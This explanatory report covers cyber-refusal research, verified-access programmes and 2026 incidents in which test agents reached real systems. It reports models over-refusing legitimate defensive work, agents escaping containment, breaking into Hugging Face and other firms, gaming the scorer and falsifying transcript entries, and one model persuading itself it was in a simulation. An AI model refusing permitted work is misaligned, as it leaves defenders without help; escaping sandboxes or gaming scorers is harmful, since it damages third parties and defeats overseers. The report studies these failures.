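*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.5%. The models refused most often when asked to make systems harder to attack (43.8%) or to analyse malware (34.3%). They never refused to analyse logs.

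Mentioning authorization seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said something like "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have been more likely to say this when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. When Campbell and colleagues removed such claims from refused requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, but a model that refuses inconsistently would accept some requests on a second try anyway. They suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks.

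The newer models in *CyberDualEval* differed in how they responded to users' explanations of themselves. On a set of 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 accepted 53.4% of safe requests without an explanation and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one, depending on who the user claimed to be, such as a student or a company's security engineer. Three other models hardly changed. A model has good reason to ignore a claim that any attacker could copy, but refusing more often because of it penalizes honest users for explaining themselves.

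Some defensive tasks draw few refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* also had the models search a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two attacks on it. Fable 5 had refused every Cybench attempt, but only five of its 93 attempts at these questions involved a refusal, and none of Sol's did.

Refusals hindered Hugging Face's response to a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. SC Media reports the attack involved more than 17,000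 actions. Hugging Face says its AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, so the refusals look like classifier errors rather than policy. The contest agents had searched their logs a little at a time, whereas Hugging Face submitted real attack commands and exploit code in bulk. That may explain the difference, since much of the text being filtered would have been the same as what an attacker might submit.

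### The argument over strict refusal

One reason for strict refusal is that attackers lie about who they are. Jones and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which the attackers passed off the tasks they gave its model as legitimate security testing. A model's help can also be very useful to attackers, as DeepSeek's improvement from 15 exploits to 26 shows.

Anthropic adds that strictness let it offer Fable 5's other abilities to the public. This is a good argument if the alternative was to hold the model back, as the company had done with Mythos Preview. A programmer who is sometimes wrongly blocked is still better off than one who can't use the model at all.

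Critics reply that strict refusals restrain defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face complained that safeguards blocked its investigation while "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can choose models that don't refuse, whereas defenders often have to use the products their employers allow. They expect the problem to get worse as defenders hand more work to autonomous agents, which may not be able to rephrase a blocked request or ask a person for help.

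The best figures for this argument come from *CyberDualEval*, where none of the three open-weight models refused more than ten of the 1,290 requests, and they completed between 59% and 64% of the risky tasks that the team could check. A criminal whom Opus 5.5 refuses can therefore use a capable open model instead. But these tasks all used known flaws, so the results don't show that open models are as good as frontier models at finding new ones. Open models are about four months behind at hacking, so refusing requests that only a frontier model can fulfill still gives defenders some time.

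The Hugging Face case supports the critics less than it seems to. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents in an internal test, not criminals using an open model, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face also found a substitute quickly, and running it in-house kept stolen credentials and attack data away from outside companies. SC Media quotes Hugging Face's advice to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. That is sensible for a technology company, but a small hospital is unlikely to have the hardware or staff to do it.

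Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a model's ability becomes a threat only if attackers have a reason to adopt it, such as lower costs. Research had shown that language models could write good phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Writing the emails may never have been the hard part. If so, refusing to help with them would prevent little harm, but this is less reassuring for models that can carry out most of an attack themselves.

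The earlier cost example can take substitutes into account. If an attacker could do a share a of the harm with an open model anyway, the larger margin is worth having only if a malicious request would lead to harm of more than

$4,440 / (1 − a).

If the attacker has no substitute, the figure stays at $4,440. If an open model is 80% as useful to the attacker, it rises to $22,200, and it grows without limit as that share approaches 100%. Strict refusal is therefore easiest to justify for new exploits that only a frontier model can write, and hardest to justify for debugging or analysing a past attack. Anthropic's rule on finding flaws follows similar logic, but its safety margin also blocks some harmless work.

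Better judgement of individual requests would reduce some of these problems. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), which AISI partly funded, argues that refusing whole topics is too crude and proposes weighing how much each request would help attack and defence. A filter that did this well would have let Hugging Face read its own logs. It would do little for the penetration tester, because the tester's request helps an attacker as much as the client.

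## Access to versions of a model that refuse less

Under verified access, a company checks who people are and what their work is for, then gives those who pass a version of its model that refuses less. It does this because it can't tell from a request alone whether a penetration tester or a thief wrote it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer verified access to defenders and make separate arrangements for the outsiders who evaluate their models.

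OpenAI launched its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the need for the scheme with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from an owner who wants to repair a program or an intruder who wants to attack one. The scheme is now called Daybreak.

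### How a defender joins Daybreak

As of November 2026, OpenAI requires individual applicants to be adults with a paid account and a hardware security key, a small physical device used for signing in. Applicants first set up at least two secure sign-in methods, which turns off passwords and text-message codes, then prove their identity and register the key for Daybreak. OpenAI weighs the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could contribute to wider security. Completing every step doesn't guarantee approval. Organizations apply separately, and OpenAI may ask about their security skills and planned work. After approval, the ordinary safeguards still apply to requests until somebody turns Daybreak on.

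There are two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and exploit writing, and individuals can't apply for it.

| Model (November 2026) | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
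| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a further approval |

Blue therefore makes no difference on Astra or its successor, though OpenAI says it is working on extending fewer refusals on Astra to Blue.

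Members of either tier may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and can't resell their access or build it into a product for outsiders. OpenAI's policy also counts ordinary security work as abuse if the person doing it lacks authorization.

The identity check doesn't establish that a member has permission to attack a particular target. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same requests at different levels of access. The first request was to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, but the trusted-access version wrote the exploit. The next request was to try it on a live web address. The trusted-access version refused, but the specialist model GPT-5.5-Cyber complied and broke into a test server. The published exchange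 doesn't show who owned the address. OpenAI relies on the member's promise to attack only permitted targets, and on knowing whom to hold responsible afterwards.

At the top tier, the remaining ban is mostly on working without permission. In May OpenAI listed credential theft among the malicious activities its safeguards still blocked. In August it advertised GPT-5.6-Cyber by showing the model comply with a request to write a tool that decrypts a browser's saved cookies. Those cookies can give someone access to another person's accounts. A red team might well need such a tool, but a thief who got hold of a Red account could use it to break into accounts.

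### Looser models and stronger models

A request can fail because a filter blocks it or because the model's training leads it to decline. When OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue in August, it removed only the filter. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version responded to advanced requests, such as requests to chain exploits or get around a login.

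| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filter made almost no difference here, yet the same model's score on Cybench had risen from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account. This is probably because the model itself doesn't refuse contest puzzles, which only trigger the filter, but does refuse to attack systems in real use. An evaluator promised a model "without safeguards" should therefore ask whether only the filter is off, because if so, a low score may still be mostly due to refusals.

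OpenAI chose the requests itself, and the percentages count responses regardless of quality. A model that refuses less isn't necessarily a better hacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed every other OpenAI model at every task, which OpenAI's post contradicts.

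GPT-6 Cyber seems to refuse less and to be more capable. The Vanguard USA quotes OpenAI's claim that the model beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". That is the right comparison for judging ability, although it rests on OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help keep an agent from straying onto someone else's network, but it doesn't protect against a user who lies about the scope.

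### Growth from February to November

The February pilot came with $10 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse less. The model could also take compiled programs apart to look for malware or flaws without the source code. At first, only vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers had access to it.

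Two days later OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as the first recipients of the credits. Socket and Semgrep protect the outside code that companies build into their software, and Calif and Trail of Bits research vulnerabilities. The other participants it listed were mostly large companies, including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Nvidia.

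The Blue and Red tiers followed on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. On the same day, OpenAI expanded a partner programme that builds the cyber models into security companies' products, as described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). A small firm can benefit from those products without passing OpenAI's checks itself.

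OpenAI made the largest commitment in September, when *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for organizations that protect essential services. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company wants defenders to use it within six months. Eligible groups include water systems, the electric grid, local government, smaller banks and open-source projects. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in credits to states and utilities after attacks on American water systems.

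Credit at list price costs OpenAI less than the headline figure of $1 billion. Max Justicz, a hobbyist whose case appears below, spent about $5,000 to find several exploits, and the credit could cover 200,000 efforts of that size. Most water utilities don't have anyone to confirm and fix what so much searching would find, so the training may be worth more to them than the credit. OpenAI is testing the training with an initial group of public bodies and water systems through MS-ISAC, which shares information about threats among American public organizations, but it hasn't said how large the group is.

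Membership figures are too vague to show how fast the programme has grown. OpenAI cited "thousands" of individual defenders in April and "thousands" of professionals in November. Help Net Security's September count of 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces is hard to compare with April's hundreds of teams, because one organization may have several workspaces.

Work in a bug bounty can also lead to access. Hacktron, a security company, had reported flaws through OpenAI's bounty programme before the two became partners. According to Zhang's *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's engineers to look for flaws in OpenAI's connections with other companies' services, with broader model access through Daybreak Red. Because they will be testing OpenAI's own software, the arrangement provides little evidence of how well the models hack. A white hat without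 an invitation might earn one in the same way, though a path that begins with unpaid searching suits established researchers best.

### How Anthropic's scheme differs

Anthropic was more selective with Project Glasswing, choosing which organizations could use Mythos Preview and, later, Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presents OpenAI's April expansion, a week after Mythos Preview, as a response to Anthropic.

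In its announcement that month, OpenAI seemed to criticize the Glasswing approach without naming it. It wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend as far as possible on objective checks such as identity verification. OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's practice. It gives GPT-6 Cyber only to Red organizations it has approved for that model, and neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access.

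The main difference is in the lower tier. An individual with the right documents and equipment can apply for Daybreak Blue, whereas Fable 5's classifiers block much professional security work regardless of who the user is. Anthropic's approach gives fewer bad actors access, but it leaves many more defenders subject to the public model's refusals.

### What an identity check can and can't do

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a version of a model that refuses less, and 100 of them are malicious. If the check admits 10% of the malicious applicants and 80% of the honest ones, it lets in 10 attackers and 7,920 defenders. The share of attackers falls from one in 100 to one in 793. If each defender's access prevents $1,000 of harm, the scheme prevents more harm than it causes as long as the average attacker causes less than $792,000 of extra harm. Without the check, the limit would be $99,000.

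If thieves take over 0.5% of the honest members' accounts, that adds about 40 attackers, four times as many as got past the identity check. This is a good reason for OpenAI to insist on hardware keys, since a stolen password is useless on an account that doesn't accept passwords. But a key can't protect a computer that an attacker already controls, and it can't detect an honest-looking member with bad intentions.

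OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the checks aren't expected to prevent all misuse, so the company also monitors how members use the models. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI added monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber and had the model check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

Monitoring has a drawback for honest users, because a security firm's requests may contain a client's source code and unpatched flaws. Some customers ask for zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store their requests, but OpenAI warned in April that this might limit their access to models that refuse less, because it would be less able to see what they were doing. A firm with strict confidentiality duties may have to choose between using the best model and protecting its client's secrets. Running an open model in-house, as Hugging Face did in July,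 avoids this choice.

### What outside evaluators receive

Defenders only need the model to complete the task, but evaluators measuring its ability also have to know that no refusal, hidden filter or switch to a weaker model lowered the score. Evaluators also want the model before its release, when the result can still affect what the company does.

In April OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, so that they could test its ability and its safeguards. Academic teams have had less consistent access, as two recent benchmarks show. The SEC-bench Pro team could not test newer Claude models because safeguards blocked its work. Lee and Brumley (2026) tested Mythos Preview in *EXPLOITBENCH*, but only under a collaboration agreement.

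| Tester | Access | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unreleased models, some with cyber safeguards off, and GPT-5.4-Cyber | Public money and the companies' consent |
| CAISI | GPT-5.4-Cyber, and Fable 5's old and new safeguards | Public money and the companies' consent |
| Irregular | Frontier models that clients ask it to assess, including GPT-6 Astra | Clients, including the companies it tests |
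| ExploitBench team | Mythos Preview before any general release | A collaboration agreement |
| *Beyond Success Rate* testers | OpenAI's models with fewer refusals | A verified account |
| SEC-bench Pro team | Models on ordinary services | Whatever the safeguards let through |

The agreement changed ExploitBench's results. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine, with the official fix for each, and leaves the engine's normal protections on. It measures how far the model gets through 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running commands of its choice. Software grades every stage, so the results don't depend on another AI system's judgment. For example, it compares the faulty and fixed versions of the engine to confirm that the model has triggered the flaw, and it tests the building blocks of an exploit with random values the model can't predict.

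Eight public models usually reached the faulty code, but in the standard set-up none of them went on to run their own commands. GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview did so for 18 of the 41 flaws in the standard set-up. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for such a flaw in the deployed version of V8, so the skill is worth money as well as dangerous.

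The public models were a poor guide to what language models could already do and to what they would do in the near future. If Lee and Brumley had tested only those models, readers might reasonably have concluded in May that language models could hardly ever finish an exploit against a hardened browser engine. But a company already had a model that could do it 44% of the time, and within months OpenAI reported 100% for Astra on the same benchmark.

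The team put its code and the public models' transcripts online, so anyone can check or repeat those runs. Outsiders can't repeat the Mythos Preview runs unless they also get access to that model. Companies also withdraw models. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer service on 1 February 2027, after which nobody will be able to rerun a test on it there.

### Short deadlines and shared connections

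Permission to test a model doesn't guarantee enough time or computing power. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some evaluators who once had weeks to study a model before its release now had days. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, so they soon reached its usage limit and couldn't finish large tests.

This fits current tests badly. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so 12 such runs, one after another, would take about 7.7 days. A tester can finish sooner by running several at once, but a usage limit restricts that. Someone with four days would have to do only about six runs on one range or stop each run early. Both make the result less reliable, and stopping early also makes the model look weaker than it is.

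ExploitBench reduces one part of this problem by limiting turns instead of hours. A turn is one round of reasoning and one action, and each model gets 300. Lee and Brumley point out that under a time limit, a model would do worse just because its provider was slow that day. In another benchmark, some models completed about eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours. But even 300 turns on 41 flaws may take more usage than a tight cap allows.

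Good test material is getting expensive as well. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his firm for a harder version of a popular benchmark, built from serious unpublished flaws. He said that doing this responsibly would mean buying the flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with 40 flaws, the number in BountyBench, would cost $2 million to $4 million. It would also lose its usefulness quickly, since its owner could hardly justify leaving the flaws unrepaired for long.

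Testing time is limited partly because companies are racing to release models and partly because running the models for so long is expensive. A four-day test can therefore happen without bad faith, but its effect on the score is the same either way.

### Who pays, who publishes and who can be cut off

Lawrence Chan, formerly of the research organization METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short deadlines and limited connections to this dependence.

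The clearest case is an evaluator that the company pays. Suppose the company pays it $2 million a year, and an unwelcome report makes it 10 percentage points more likely that the evaluator loses three years of that work. The report then costs the evaluator $600,000 in expected revenue, even if the company never threatens anything. An evaluator with many clients depends less on each one, but only a few companies build frontier models, and they may all prefer a tactful tester.

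Irregular's published work shows no sign that it softens its results to please its clients, though the evidence is thin. Its report on Astra found no successful attack on fully hardened targets, which is more reassuring than OpenAI's own Critical rating might suggest. Irregular had nothing to gain from understating the model's ability, though, because OpenAI had already announced that rating. A case in which a paid firm found an ability that its client had denied would be a better test.

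AISI is publicly funded and doesn't depend on OpenAI's money, but it could lose access to early versions of OpenAI's models if the company stopped cooperating. However, AISI regularly publishes under its own name and reports the faults in its tests, and a company that shut it out would attract attention.

CAISI is in a weaker position because its opinion of Fable 5 reached the public through Anthropic, the model's developer. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers considered the model's safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its own research. Its assessment may have been fair, but readers can't see what it tested or what reservations it had. The NSA's classified benchmark has the same weakness.

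Governments can also cut off access. The export controls of June 2026 took Mythos 5 away even from vetted defenders. An academic group with foreign members could have lost access to it halfway through a study.

Evaluators' dependence on the company would matter less if they had a right to publish after a fixed period, with a further delay only for details that could help an attacker. Paying them from a fund that no single company controlled would also help, as would requiring a company to explain publicly why it had ended a tester's access. The company would still control its model, but it would be harder for it to punish evaluators for honest reports.

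### Evaluators inside the company

According to ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged the same month that OpenAI would match the commitment.

The idea answers a complaint that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, made publicly that summer. He argued that public release was no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests. An evaluator who starts a week before release is too late to catch this, but one who works inside the company could test each version as it appears, without sharing a slow connection with many other evaluators.

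The White House accord has since set a deadline of the end of December for a related promise to have outside safety auditors. An auditor could satisfy that wording by reviewing documents and controls, without running a hacking test, so the accord alone doesn't deliver what Amodei proposed.

Embedding also makes independence harder in some ways. The evaluators would see trade secrets, so the company would have a good reason to impose confidentiality rules and could use it as an excuse to make them broad. They would also work every day beside people whose product they might have to criticize. Bank regulators who work inside large banks face similar pressures, but they have legal powers and the state pays them. An evaluator under a voluntary pledge has only the powers the company grants. The arrangement would be much more useful if evaluators could see the model without its safeguards, choose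 their own tests and publish conclusions the company dislikes.

### The case against the gatekeepers

Critics of verified access say it favours large organizations. OpenAI has argued that its defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", but independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. The billion-dollar programme started in the United States and is due to expand to partner countries. Defenders in non-partner countries may have to wait while attackers there use open models.

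The best evidence for giving individuals access is the work of Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics start-up, who looks for security flaws as a hobby. A scheme limited to big security firms would have excluded him. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw that could let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. He pointed the model at code where he had once found another bug and asked it to find something at least as bad. The search took two hours. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, repaired the flaw, and nobody is known to have exploited it.

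His experience also supports the opposite complaint, that access is too easy to get. Justicz said he joined by uploading only a photo of his driver's licence. OpenAI has since required individual members to use a hardware key, which makes accounts harder to steal but doesn't screen out owners who mean harm. If a hobbyist can use this access to find a way into Ubuntu servers in an afternoon, a criminal with a clean record could join and do the same.

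Justicz thinks that OpenAI later weakened Blue. Under the November rules, Blue does not reduce refusals on Astra and several other recent models, which may be part of what he noticed. Security professionals complained to Fernholz that such limits handicap them while attackers use open models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is strongest for work that open models already do well. For other work, delaying Blue members by a few months also delays any attackers among them, and Red remains open to organizations that need more.

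OpenAI could narrow the gap by letting experienced individuals qualify for Red through their record. Responsibly reporting a dozen serious flaws is better evidence of good faith than having a registered company address. Hacktron's bounty work seems to have counted in roughly this way, and a lone researcher's could too. A record takes years to build, so newcomers and people from countries without bounty programmes would still be at a disadvantage.

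Companies' best argument for choosing their own examiners is that somebody has to keep a dangerous model away from careless or dishonest testers, since a single leak of an unrestricted model could do more damage than a year of weak tests. This justifies vetting testers for security and competence, but not letting the company pick among those who pass or drop one who reports something awkward. A government institute or an independent body could keep the list of qualified testers, and the company could draw from it by rotation. Testers who have no agreement with the company run the risk that it or a prosecutor may treat their work as an attack.

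## Tests that reached real systems

To measure a model's hacking ability, testers switch off the filters that would limit it and give it tools, a large budget and a goal. A criminal would choose much the same set-up, and the model may be very good at hacking, so the test is harmless only as long as something separates the model from other people's computers. In 2026 that separation failed several times, and AI agents broke into the systems of organizations that had never agreed to take part.

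### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of those that caused trouble ran on a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company left its production classifiers off to measure the models' underlying ability. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

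The agents were supposed to work separately, with no way to reach outsiders, but they found an unapproved way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. There they ran code on 41 production "workers", which process users' datasets, and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They got from the first worker to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure in less than 13 hours. Along the way they misused another service's user account and an application belonging to a cloud company's customer.

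Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI staff followed up an alert about odd activity in their research systems and traced it to an ExploitGym run. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and called the company, which had seen the same credentials stolen. The attack had by then been over for a week, and OpenAI had not knowingly stopped it. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and outside investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

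Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier chances OpenAI had to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI fixed what it had found and restarted cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

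OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't yet understand how much the agents were communicating. Incentives may also have mattered, because stopping a large test delays the people running it, while the danger of letting it continue fell largely on a company that didn't know the test existed.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

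OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct final answers without solving the tasks. They expected the scorer to check how they got those answers too, and tried to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

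This account fits the events better than a simple theft of answers, since it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. Keeping test questions off the internet might be enough if agents only wanted solutions, but it wouldn't have removed the motive here, because these agents were trying to find out about the marking.

The test itself contributed to the agents' behavior. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% can't be solved in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion. Testers want persistence and large budgets so that agents show their full ability, but on an impossible task these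 gave the agents more time to look for a way around it.

The behaviour also spoiled the measurement. An agent that cheats to get its answer earns a score it doesn't deserve, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed contained small falsified entries. But the break-in was evidence of ability that no score had captured, because the agents got deep into a real company's production systems, although exposed passwords helped them.

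OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could remove non-public information from the text. It agreed on the seven questions with the investigators and had added only one of them itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that it formally began on 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 in free model credits. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators caught several mistakes and expect that they missed others. The broad story is probably right, but the exact counts are less reliable.

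### Other tests that went wrong

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. All six involved test environments run by Irregular. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it on.

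AISI had a different problem because it had deliberately turned on internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet without escaping its test environment.

| Test | Date | Stated cause | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model | July 2026 | Containment failed, and persistent agents faced impossible tasks | Hugging Face lost credentials, code and some private data |
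| Anthropic with Irregular, Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later, disclosed 30 July | Internet left on by mistake, and the fictional target shared a name with a real company | Credentials taken and several hundred rows of a company's production data exposed |
| Anthropic with Irregular, Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later, disclosed 30 July | Internet left on by mistake | Malicious software ran on 15 real systems, and a security company lost credentials |
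| Anthropic with Irregular, a research model | April 2026 or later, disclosed 30 July | Internet left on by mistake | About 9,000 targets scanned and one company's application broken into |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | Disclosed 4 August 2026 | Internet on deliberately, safeguards off | 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, with no real-world harm found |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that did 10,000 such runs a month would expect a break-in about every ten weeks, so even a rare failure matters at this scale. The estimate is rough because four of the six runs shared one faulty set-up.

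In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their aims match what their developer wants. A month later, it attributed them to both. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company on its models' "motivated reasoning" and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

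The later view is more convincing because a configuration mistake explains how the models reached real systems, but not what they did once they had noticed. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real, and never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped when it realized that its target was real, which is encouraging, but one run isn't enough to show that newer models behave better.

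### Pauses, inquiries and the incentive not to look

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It soon resumed its own tests. Reuters reported on 31 August that external tests of unreleased models had resumed after several weeks, with new safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It moved 150 product engineers to security work. At $500,000 a year each, an invented but plausible figure, they would cost more than $6 million a month.

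OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It did not automatically allow less dangerous cyber tests to restart. The wider training pauses of August and September were in addition to these measures.

These consequences give companies a strong reason to contain their tests, and perhaps also a reason to test less. A pause also harms safety, because it leaves even less time for outside evaluators, who already had too little.

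The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out in a letter that Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and added that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios has reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach probably didn't prompt it.

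The most awkward incentive is to leave old records unsearched. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. If Anthropic hadn't searched its transcripts, those incidents might never have come to light, and the company would have avoided the critical letter and much of the expense. As with testing for a dangerous ability in the payoff model, a company may be better off not reading its old logs if nobody else is likely to find out what they contain.

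Wijk and colleagues write that they tried not to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. The concern is sensible, but it can lead investigators to soften their examination so that companies remain willing to be examined.

The victims had to investigate, change passwords and clean up. The developer's test budget doesn't cover that work unless someone makes the developer pay for it. At least one company seems to have been relaxed about using other people's systems. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that when he mentioned the cost of buying unpublished flaws for a harder benchmark, a frontier developer replied that its model could simply look for new ones on the open internet.

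### Who pays when a hired firm runs the test

Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it doesn't say who will compensate the three organizations or what its contract with Irregular provides. No court seems to have decided a case like this, so liability depends on general legal rules, which vary between countries and between American states.

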